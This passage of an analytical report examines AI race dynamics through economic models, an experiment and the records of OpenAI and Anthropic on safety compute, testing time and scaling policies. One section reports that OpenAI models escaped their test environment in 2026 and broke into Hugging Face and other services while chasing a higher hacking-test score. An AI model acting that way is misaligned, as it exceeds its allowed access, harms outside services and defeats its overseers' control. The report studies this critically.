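The figures in the row for three racing developers are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their compute into research, then set the strength of the prize so that they would choose that share. The size of the prize, the safety share and the growth of compute are assumptions too. The model produces the other rows, including the 69 months.

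Those rows depend heavily on how safety knowledge grows. After 18 months it multiplies hazard by 0.21, and after 69 months by 0.003. If safety research stalls without stronger models to study, most of the benefit of waiting disappears. With no safety learning, delay only adds months of exposure, and neither the racing developers nor the common rule would slow development. The rows also depend on compute growing almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, which lets developers finish while using 0.06 percent of it for capability research. Somebody would have to pay for those chips while the models barely improved.

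A lower starting risk shrinks the benefit but does not remove it. When Gan refitted the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule cut that chance to 3.8 percent. Arrival would then take about 48 months under the paper's formula.

Spending more on safety helps much less than slowing down. If all three developers raise their safety share from 5 to 25 percent and still race, the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share under the common rule, it is 4.1 percent. One reason is diminishing returns, since five times the safety compute makes knowledge grow only 1.6 times as fast. The other is that safer development makes speed less risky, so the developers raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. That leaves no compute for customers, but developers in Gan's model lose no income by this because they earn none from customers along the way. Real companies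 need that income to pay for chips, so they could not raise their research share as much.

Restraint by one developer alone also achieves little. If one developer cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06 percent, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction in risk is about 27 percent of what the rule achieves when it binds all three. Gan expects that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it lets each company set its own speed.

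More surprisingly, Gan finds that full openness would work as well as the common rule. If every developer published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear all the extra danger its own research caused. In practice, open releases are late and incomplete, so the publisher keeps a head start. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too.

Gan fixes the share of compute that developers spend on safety, so the model does not show that racing lowers it. In the model, racing raises risk by leaving less time for safety research before the most dangerous models arrive. A company could therefore report a steady safety share while the race made its work much riskier.

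### When rivals can hold each other back

Developers in Gan's model pick one research share and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety methods can handle models up to a certain capability, and that threshold rises at a constant rate g, which is between 0 and 1. Full-speed development has a rate of 1. A disaster can permanently end both companies' profits, but only when the leading model is above the threshold.

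A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Whether the two companies can keep from advancing faster than safety does depends on how dangerous racing is. The table uses α = 2 and β = 1, in the model's units of time.

| Danger from racing | If g = 0.5 | If g = 0.9 | Stable behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | below 0.5 | below 0.1 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
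| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | above 1 | above 0.2 | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

Greater danger makes restraint easier, because each company has more to lose. Faster safety research also helps, because the companies give up less by waiting for it. In the middle range, both companies would prefer that they both slow down, but they can still end up racing. In one example with a danger of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced too. Although the loss is small, a leader that cares only about profit will keep racing to avoid it.

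Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose g is 0.5 and rivals see a model only six months after its developer builds it. A company that starts racing in secret gains three months' worth of full-speed development before its rivals can respond, and keeps that lead even if they then race too. In the middle range, companies will therefore keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. OpenAI and Anthropic, with their powerful unreleased models, would have this problem. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models could reduce the problem.

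This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams were safest when they knew least. The results differ because those teams choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Companies that choose repeatedly can also use it to reward restraint and respond when a rival speeds up. Frontier developers choose repeatedly, so the second case is closer to theirs, at least while no single model settles the race.

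*Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, models how distrust can keep companies racing. Each company suspects that its rival may be of a type that never stops. If that suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster, even when each would prefer to stop if the other did. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis both said in January 2026 that they would prefer to slow down if everyone else did. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

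### An experiment with paired players

All these models assume that people respond to a race by calculating. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people actually respond. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them up and told them to imagine running two companies in a technology race. The analysis covers 338 people, 44 percent of them from South Africa.

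In each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The payoffs in points were:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

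In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe end up with 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe and the maximum risk is 90 percent, each can expect about 7. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the race with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and can expect about 99. So even at the highest risk, players are strongly tempted to edge ahead.

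Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that choices would differ between the two higher levels and would be linked to people's general willingness to gamble, but they found neither effect. They added the 10 percent group later, and it differed modestly from the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

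The main findings come from unplanned analyses. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. The odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one, which would raise a 50 percent chance to between 65 and 70 percent. Some of this difference may exist because certain pairs were more reckless than others. In the planned analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

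The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3, which would turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. The result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the data as evidence that players fear falling behind, which is plausible but only weakly supported by the experiment.

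These results may apply only partly to companies. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition itself makes people less careful. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt people who had no say. Participants had no colleagues, board or reputation to think about, and only a few pounds at stake. The tendency to answer a rival's move in kind is the most likely to carry over, because it has appeared many times in experiments on other repeated games. If developers match each other's shortcuts, they may also match each other's restraint, which pacing requires.

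### Cheap compute

Chips get cheaper for everyone, which lets developers buy more of both capability and safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked whether safety gains or loses overall. In their model, more safety compute makes AI safer with elasticity α, more capability compute improves performance with elasticity β, and better performance makes safety harder to achieve with elasticity θ. (This α and β have nothing to do with the profit rates above.) If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

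c^(α − θβ)

When α, β and θ are all 0.5, doubling all compute improves those odds by about 19 percent. If θ is 1.5 instead, doubling worsens them by about 16 percent, and the developer has to shift compute towards safety to keep them unchanged. Among identical competitors, cheaper compute lowers safety whenever θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues tested this on many sets of numbers but did not prove it.

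Nobody knows the value of θ. It is probably low for teaching a model to follow instructions and higher for checking whether a model deceives its testers, since a cleverer model is harder to catch. If θ is high, a constant safety share gives less protection as compute grows.

### When customers, courts and regulators reward safety

Companies in most industries invest in safety without any agreement between rivals. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, attributes this to customers who avoid dangerous products, courts that make companies pay for harm, and regulators that set minimum standards. All three pressures give AI developers some reason to be careful, but Askell and her colleagues expect them to be weaker than in other industries.

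Customers can reward safety only if they can assess it, and few can judge how a neural network will behave in an unusual situation. They also have little reason to pay to protect others. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars over a brake fault that endangered occupants, pedestrians and other drivers. A carmaker that answered only to its buyers would spend too little on preventing such harm. Liability is supposed to correct this, but in 2019 it was unclear who had to pay when an autonomous system hurt someone. Courts also cannot collect more than a company owns, so the threat of damages does little to deter a company from risking a catastrophe whose damage would far exceed its assets.

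These incentives therefore favour some kinds of safety work over others. If a coding agent deletes customers' files, its developer loses business within days and will want to fix it even during a race. Research on preventing rare disasters has no similar pressure from customers behind it, so it is likely to be cut first if competition squeezes safety budgets.

Askell and colleagues treat this as a collective action problem, since many companies would be more cautious if their rivals were too. The problem is easier to solve if being first brings little advantage, and they say the advantage may be small. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, as Chinese developers have done. A company that expects rivals to catch up soon has less to gain from rushing.

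### Would a secure leader spend more on safety?

A developer six months ahead of its closest rival can spend up to six months testing and repairing a model and still release first, while a one-week lead leaves at most a week for that work. Askell and colleagues point out that in a race without a finish line, a bigger gap between first and second place gives the leader less reason to trade safety for speed. In Gan's model, a rule that delays every developer by at most a year cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent, so even a limited delay could be valuable.

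But a leader that uses its lead this way makes only its own system safer. In Gan's model, any developer can cause a catastrophe, which is one reason one company's restraint achieves so little. If a second developer releases a careless system six months later, the leader's caution has only delayed the danger. The leader helps much more if it shares what it has learned about safety, or if it persuades the others to slow down through its own success.

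A developer also needs a long enough lead to have time for extra safety testing. OpenAI's compute lead over Anthropic, worth less than three months, would not have left time for much, and neither would Anthropic's week at the top of the Capabilities Index.

The prospect of a secure lead does harm before anyone has one. Gan varied how much the prize depends on arriving early:

| How a one-year head start changes the odds of winning against a rival | Compute for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
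| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 times | 8% | 49% |
| 2.5 times | 50% | 75% |
| 6 times | 95% | 81% |

Developers act on their expectations, so a mistaken belief in a decisive lead would have the same effect as a correct one. Anthropic's 2023 forecast and OpenAI's 2026 memo have held up poorly as claims about close rivals, but people who believed them had a reason to race. By the same logic, convincing evidence that leads do not last would make the industry safer.

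Jensen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made compute cheaper for only one developer. If better performance makes safety hard enough to achieve, a modest discount lowers safety because it strengthens one competitor without putting the other out of the race. A very large discount raises safety, because the rival can then hardly compete and the leader can spend its cheap compute on safety. This result assumes a fixed prize for winning. If the leader also earns more from every improvement, as real developers do, it has a reason to keep improving capability even when no rival is close.

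Their results also suggest that giving a careful company a small advantage does not always make everyone safer. Suppose that two developers differ in how hard they think safety is. If only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, giving the discount to the more cautious developer is safer when they differ a lot. When they differ modestly, the discount often makes things worse. It can also make things worse when one developer fears disasters more than the other, because the careless rival responds by cutting corners. These results depend heavily on the chosen numbers.

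What would a developer do if it had no rivals at all? Gan's formula suggests that it would be very cautious. With one developer, the hurdle for a month's delay falls from 8.3 to 0.25 percent, the same as under the common rule. The monopolist in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* is much less careful. It keeps developing as long as

percentage growth in its profits > chance of disaster over the same period

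In this model, a developer would accept a 2 percent chance of destroying the company in exchange for another month of development that permanently raised its profits by 3 percent. The two models disagree mainly because Gan's developer gets a fixed reward at the end, while this developer earns more with every improvement, which is closer to how AI companies make money.

Rivals never stop earlier than this monopolist would, but they don't always go further. Both stop where the monopolist would if each can see at once when the other stops, and if a rival's progress doesn't change the percentage by which a company's own progress raises its profits. In that special case, competition adds no danger, and the only problem is that companies ignore the harm to everyone else. A company worth $1 trillion loses $10 billion on average from a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would destroy it. If the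 same disaster would cost the world $100 trillion, the world's average loss is $1 trillion, and the company would ignore the difference however secure its market position.

A monopolist would also face less pressure from customers, who would have to put up with its model's faults or use a much weaker one.

All of this assumes that companies seek only profit. Askell and colleagues consider that a worst case, because the people who run AI companies and work in them also care about the consequences. They warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Concern about the consequences would usually make a secure leader more careful than the formulas predict, but during the race it can have the opposite effect. The fear of an AGI dictatorship among OpenAI's founders is, in the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, a hostility close to 1. A team with this fear will accept a great deal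 of risk to avoid coming second because it is concerned for the world.

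## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute for safety

In the formal models, a developer chooses how careful to be, but the models don't cover whether it keeps its promises. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had at the time to controlling future AI. Less than a year later it dissolved the team at the centre of that plan, and people who knew the team's work told Fortune that the team had never received most of the promised compute.

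### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) described a four-year plan to solve the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Developers made their models behave largely by having people rate the models' answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. The plan, which needed a lot of compute, was to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one and run it on a huge scale to work out how to control stronger systems. To check that researcher, OpenAI would search automatically for bad behaviour, inspect the model's internal workings and deliberately train some badly behaved models to see whether the tests caught them.

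Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, led the new Superalignment team. The company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reports Leike's comment that this was "not a small amount". He was right, because OpenAI had roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and a fifth of that was about 20,000, more than the 16,000 H100s on which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model. At the $1.34 an hour per chip that Meta paid under its 2025 contracts, 20,000 chips would cost about $235 million a year, compared with OpenAI's annualised revenue of $2 billion at the end of 2023.

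### Refused requests for chips

In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, all of whom said that it never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reset its teams' compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more in between could ask for extra. Managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the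 decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weak model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage stopped its more ambitious projects.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman replied publicly to Leike that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes". In the remarks Fortune quoted, they stressed rigorous testing and learning from the models OpenAI was building, and did not dispute the shortage.

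The sources were anonymous, and some may have resented how the company had treated them. They also had good reason to stay anonymous, since departing staff could lose their shares under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced this term and would change it. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. The New Yorker may have relied on some of the same people, but its figure is consistent with Leike's complaint, which he made under his own name.

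### What "20 percent" meant

One of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. According to the source, the team might get 20 percent of OpenAI's 2023 compute in each of the four years, 5 percent of it each year, or 1 to 2 percent in each of the first three years and the rest of the 20 percent in the fourth. Many readers of the announcement probably thought OpenAI had promised a fifth of all the compute it would ever have. The table uses OpenAI's capacity of 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025.

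| Reading of the promise | Share of all OpenAI's compute, end of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fifth of all compute, as it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock, every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 1% of the 2023 stock for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the first reading. The second is the most natural, and it means OpenAI clearly broke its promise to the team's members. But on the last reading, OpenAI would still have been on schedule even if it had given the team almost nothing before dissolving it.

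OpenAI also pledged the compute to a research problem and said it expected many teams to contribute, so chips that other groups used on that problem could count toward the pledge. Fortune's sources described only what the Superalignment team got. OpenAI could not fairly count its ordinary work on making ChatGPT safe, because it described the new effort as an addition to that work.

The 2.1 percent is rough for several reasons:

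- The compute OpenAI had "secured" may have included chips it had ordered but not yet received. Friar writes that a developer has to commit to compute years in advance. If OpenAI had already contracted in July 2023 for everything it was running at the end of 2024, a fifth would have been 0.12 gigawatts, or about 6 percent of its capacity a year later.
- OpenAI probably had less running in July 2023 than in December, which would make the promise smaller.
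- Chips improved, so the fifth shrinks to 1.2 percent when measured in H100-equivalents.
- As a share of research compute alone, the 2.1 percent would have been about 4 percent.

Keeping the promise would have taken a large share of OpenAI's chips in 2023 but, on most of these assumptions, only a small share by the end of 2025. OpenAI refused to provide the chips during the months when they made up the largest share of its stock.

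### From six months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also cut the time it spent testing new models before release. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they now had "just days" for tests, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* notes that some had less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. One current tester called this "reckless". Some researchers also said that OpenAI no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons.

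A few days later, OpenAI published a new version of its rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three of them: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testing under the framework works as follows:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has a score, set in advance, that would suggest a dangerous level of capability.
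2. An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. If the model stays below those scores, the group can stop there.
3. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attempts by experts to misuse the model or experiments in a biology laboratory.
4. If the model does cross a threshold, the group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

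A model can therefore reach customers without any test that takes months. OpenAI said that reasoning methods let it release better models more often than before, so it needed tests that could keep up.

This is a partial defence, because a computer can run in hours a set of questions that would take human testers weeks. GPT-4 was also a new model, while OpenAI's later reasoning models reportedly shared one pretrained model, so testers could reuse much of what they had learned. But automated tests measure the real danger only indirectly. A model's score on written virology questions does not show how much it would help a novice in a laboratory, and an experiment that does show this still takes months. Testers' statements that they needed more time are better evidence that testing was too short than the number of days it lasted.

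### The clause about rivals

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires in an area of capability if another developer releases a model with a dangerous level of that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's.

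The reasoning makes sense for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, blocking the request on ChatGPT prevents little harm. But the reasoning does not work for a model that causes harm on its own. If two developers each run a model with a 1 percent chance of escaping control, the total risk is about 2 percent, because each model adds its own risk. The condition about overall risk should stop OpenAI from using the clause in such cases, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

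OpenAI included the last condition explicitly to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". It would work between two developers that both followed it, because neither could go below the other. A third developer without such a rule could still pull both down to just above its own level of safety.

The clause is strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders expected competition to affect their safety decisions, but it does not show that they ever lowered a safeguard because of competition. OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group takes into account how much risk other companies' models already pose, and the three conditions do not apply to that step.

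### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment while the company was testing their hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI said it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the models were trying to score higher on a hacking test.

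OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in OpenAI's framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such a risk before. The delay was short, since Artificial Analysis was ranking Astra by 30 September.

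The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company was still rewriting it when Astra reached that level. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some Astra training continued under stricter security while many other jobs stayed on hold, including its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

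OpenAI now uses automated detectors to monitor its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. If staff cannot dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the work. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute of the work it covers. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 promise, because it is a fraction of the monitored work and not of all OpenAI's chips. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its compute it monitors. If monitored work takes up a tenth of the total, monitoring uses 2 percent, about the same share that a fifth of the 2023 stock would have been at the end of 2025. OpenAI may therefore now use more chips to monitor its models than it promised in 2023 for research on how to control them.

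The September report on research acceleration by OpenAI shows how little the restrictions on Astra reduced its total training. In the week after 7 August, the number of chips doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The number working on other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in question, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent:

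- If Astra used 1 unit at first, it lost 0.592.
- Other models gained 0.85 × 0.592 ≈ 0.503 units. Since this was 17.2 percent of what they had, they began with about 2.9 units.
- The total fell by about 0.09 units out of 3.9.

The restrictions delayed work on OpenAI's most capable model, and the earlier two-week pause had reduced training much more sharply. But a developer that slows one model can use the chips to improve others, so such a delay slows the company as a whole less than it first appears to.

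OpenAI has been much less open about its safety staff. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left in July as the company merged safety with research under a new vice president. The Financial Times reported that at the end of that month OpenAI also disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the leaders of this research all report to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams now handle biology and hacking, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a team. The August post promises to invest "aggressively" in alignment, but neither it nor the September report gives the number of safety researchers or their share of research compute.

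Outsiders may learn more from a programme that OpenAI began in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

### How much of this was competition

Competition is only one possible reason why the Superalignment team did not get the compute it was promised. Leike's remark about "shiny products" suggests commercial pressure, but a company with no close rival also wants to launch products. Fortune's sources said who refused the team's requests but did not say that anyone cited a rival as the reason. When OpenAI made the promise, it had the best-known AI product in the world, and Google did not release its first Gemini models until five months later.

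Chips were scarce. ChatGPT and OpenAI's next models needed them too, and the promised fifth would have meant about 800 chips for each member of the 25-person safety team. Scarcity explains why some team had to go without, but not why it was this one. Answering that would require knowing how often OpenAI refused other teams' requests, which it has not published.

The boardroom crisis of November 2023 seems to have worsened the team's existing shortage of compute. Sutskever was on the board that fired Altman, and after staff revolted and Altman returned, Sutskever never came back to work. The team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Five of Fortune's sources said that the shortage got worse after this, and another said that it had existed from the beginning.

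OpenAI's leaders may also have come to doubt the team's research. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about much stronger ones. A manager with that view could refuse the team chips even without pressure from Google. But they published the reply after the team had collapsed, when they had a strong reason to present the outcome as a choice of research method.

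The evidence that competition played a role is stronger for the cuts in testing time. OpenAI linked faster tests to more frequent releases, and City AM describes the cuts as part of a race with Google, Meta and xAI. Automation made shorter tests possible, but OpenAI used it to release models sooner rather than to run more tests in the same time. Worry about rivals could explain this choice, but so could customers' impatience for better models.

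The pause of 2026, however, is evidence that competition does not prevent all restraint. OpenAI slowed down alone, shortly before a planned share offering, while Anthropic said that its own safeguards made slowing unnecessary. But OpenAI's models had just broken into other companies' systems, and the pause does not show whether a company would slow down without such a shock.

By the end of the year, OpenAI was describing competition as a problem for safety. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for shared standards. They argued that the summer's pause had been a competitive disadvantage and that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The admission comes from the people who make the decisions, although it also suits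 a company that would like its rivals to accept the same limits. Earlier, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown. OpenAI could make its own case much easier to judge by publishing how much compute each of its research teams has requested and received since 2023.

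## Anthropic's pause commitment and its 6 percent safety share

In September 2023, two months after OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to safety research, Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models if its safeguards were not ready for them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, citing competition as one of its reasons. Seven months later, it estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute. Developers rarely publish such figures.

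### The policy of 2023

Anthropic called its rules the Responsible Scaling Policy. They worked as follows:

1. Anthropic listed capabilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. For each degree of danger, it set out the safeguards it would need, which it called an AI Safety Level. Level 3 required stronger defences than Level 2 against misuse and against theft of the model.
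3. It tested its models regularly to see whether they were close to a threshold.
4. If a model was about to cross a threshold and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause.

PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fall behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the commitment as covering both the development and release of models.

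Anthropic defined Levels 2 and 3 in detail but left Level 4 and above largely undefined, so the promise was clearest for the safeguards that were easiest to build. In May 2025 it applied Level 3 to its strongest models, though it was not certain they had crossed the threshold. The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read questions and answers and block help with weapons. Anthropic found the cost reasonable and did not have to pause.

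### What Anthropic removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans widens as models get more dangerous. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation for a model that could help a science graduate make a known type of biological weapon. For a model that could automate AI research, it recommends that a developer give strong arguments that even a leading state could not do catastrophic harm by stealing the model, that even the developer's own chief executive could not misuse it, and that the model would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic's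 own plan for such a model is a set of activities, including ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work and systematic tests of the model's behaviour. A company could complete all of these and still be unable to give those arguments.

The new version also added duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts with no financial interest in the company must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and omits important information. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve. Anthropic also promised not to use contracts to stop departing staff from raising safety concerns in public, as OpenAI's exit agreements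 could have done.

Anthropic's separate roadmap sets targets that the company describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One was for Anthropic to find ways around its own weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records Anthropic's own judgment that it met this goal with an automated system on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

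It did not give up on delays entirely. An appendix describes three situations in which its obligations depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
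| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic told investors in the autumn that it might soon reach a threshold of this kind. But OpenAI tied with Anthropic on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, so the first commitment would hardly apply unless Anthropic's unreleased models were far ahead. The second commitment stops applying if even one serious competitor is careless. On public evidence, neither commitment would have required a delay at the end of 2026.

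The first commitment closely resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. It also means a faster rival would shorten any delay.

Anthropic has kept revising the rules. It lists two new versions in April and one in May, and Cotra cites another from July. The board has to approve each change after consulting the trust, but that restrains the company much less than a promise it could not rewrite.

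### How much rivals had to do with it

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It writes that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this "has not yet arisen". According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

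When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it also gave reasons that did not involve competitors. Its thresholds had turned out much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high either. Governments had done little. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build alone. RAND, a policy research organisation, calls its top level of security, which would stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

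These reasons depend on competition more than they seem to. A company that needs a safeguard nobody yet knows how to build has to pause indefinitely. It could wait for a solution if it had no rivals, but with an equal competitor it would lose its customers and staff first. Vague test results also matter less to a company that can wait for clearer ones.

Under its old rules, Anthropic had to pause if a model crossed a threshold without the matching safeguards. It dropped that rule about eight months before it told investors that its models might imminently meet its threshold for speeding up AI research. The commitment was easy to keep while such models were years away, and Anthropic gave it up before keeping it could become hard. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Some of them now consider any developer's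 safety commitments worthless.

Anthropic also needs to give more support for its claim that pausing alone could leave the world "less safe". The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* reports that in June two Anthropic staff, Favaro and Clark, made the milder argument that a lone pause would mainly change who leads. In Gan's model, a pause by one of three racing developers still reduces the risk of catastrophe, though by much less than a common rule. A lone pause would make things worse only if the company that paused had been doing a lot of good by staying in front, through its research or its influence on others.

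This is better evidence that competition weakens safety rules than anything in OpenAI's record, because Anthropic named competition as the reason in the policy itself. It is not evidence that Anthropic spent less on safety. Judging that would require several years of spending figures, and Anthropic has published a figure for only one week.

### What the 6 percent measures

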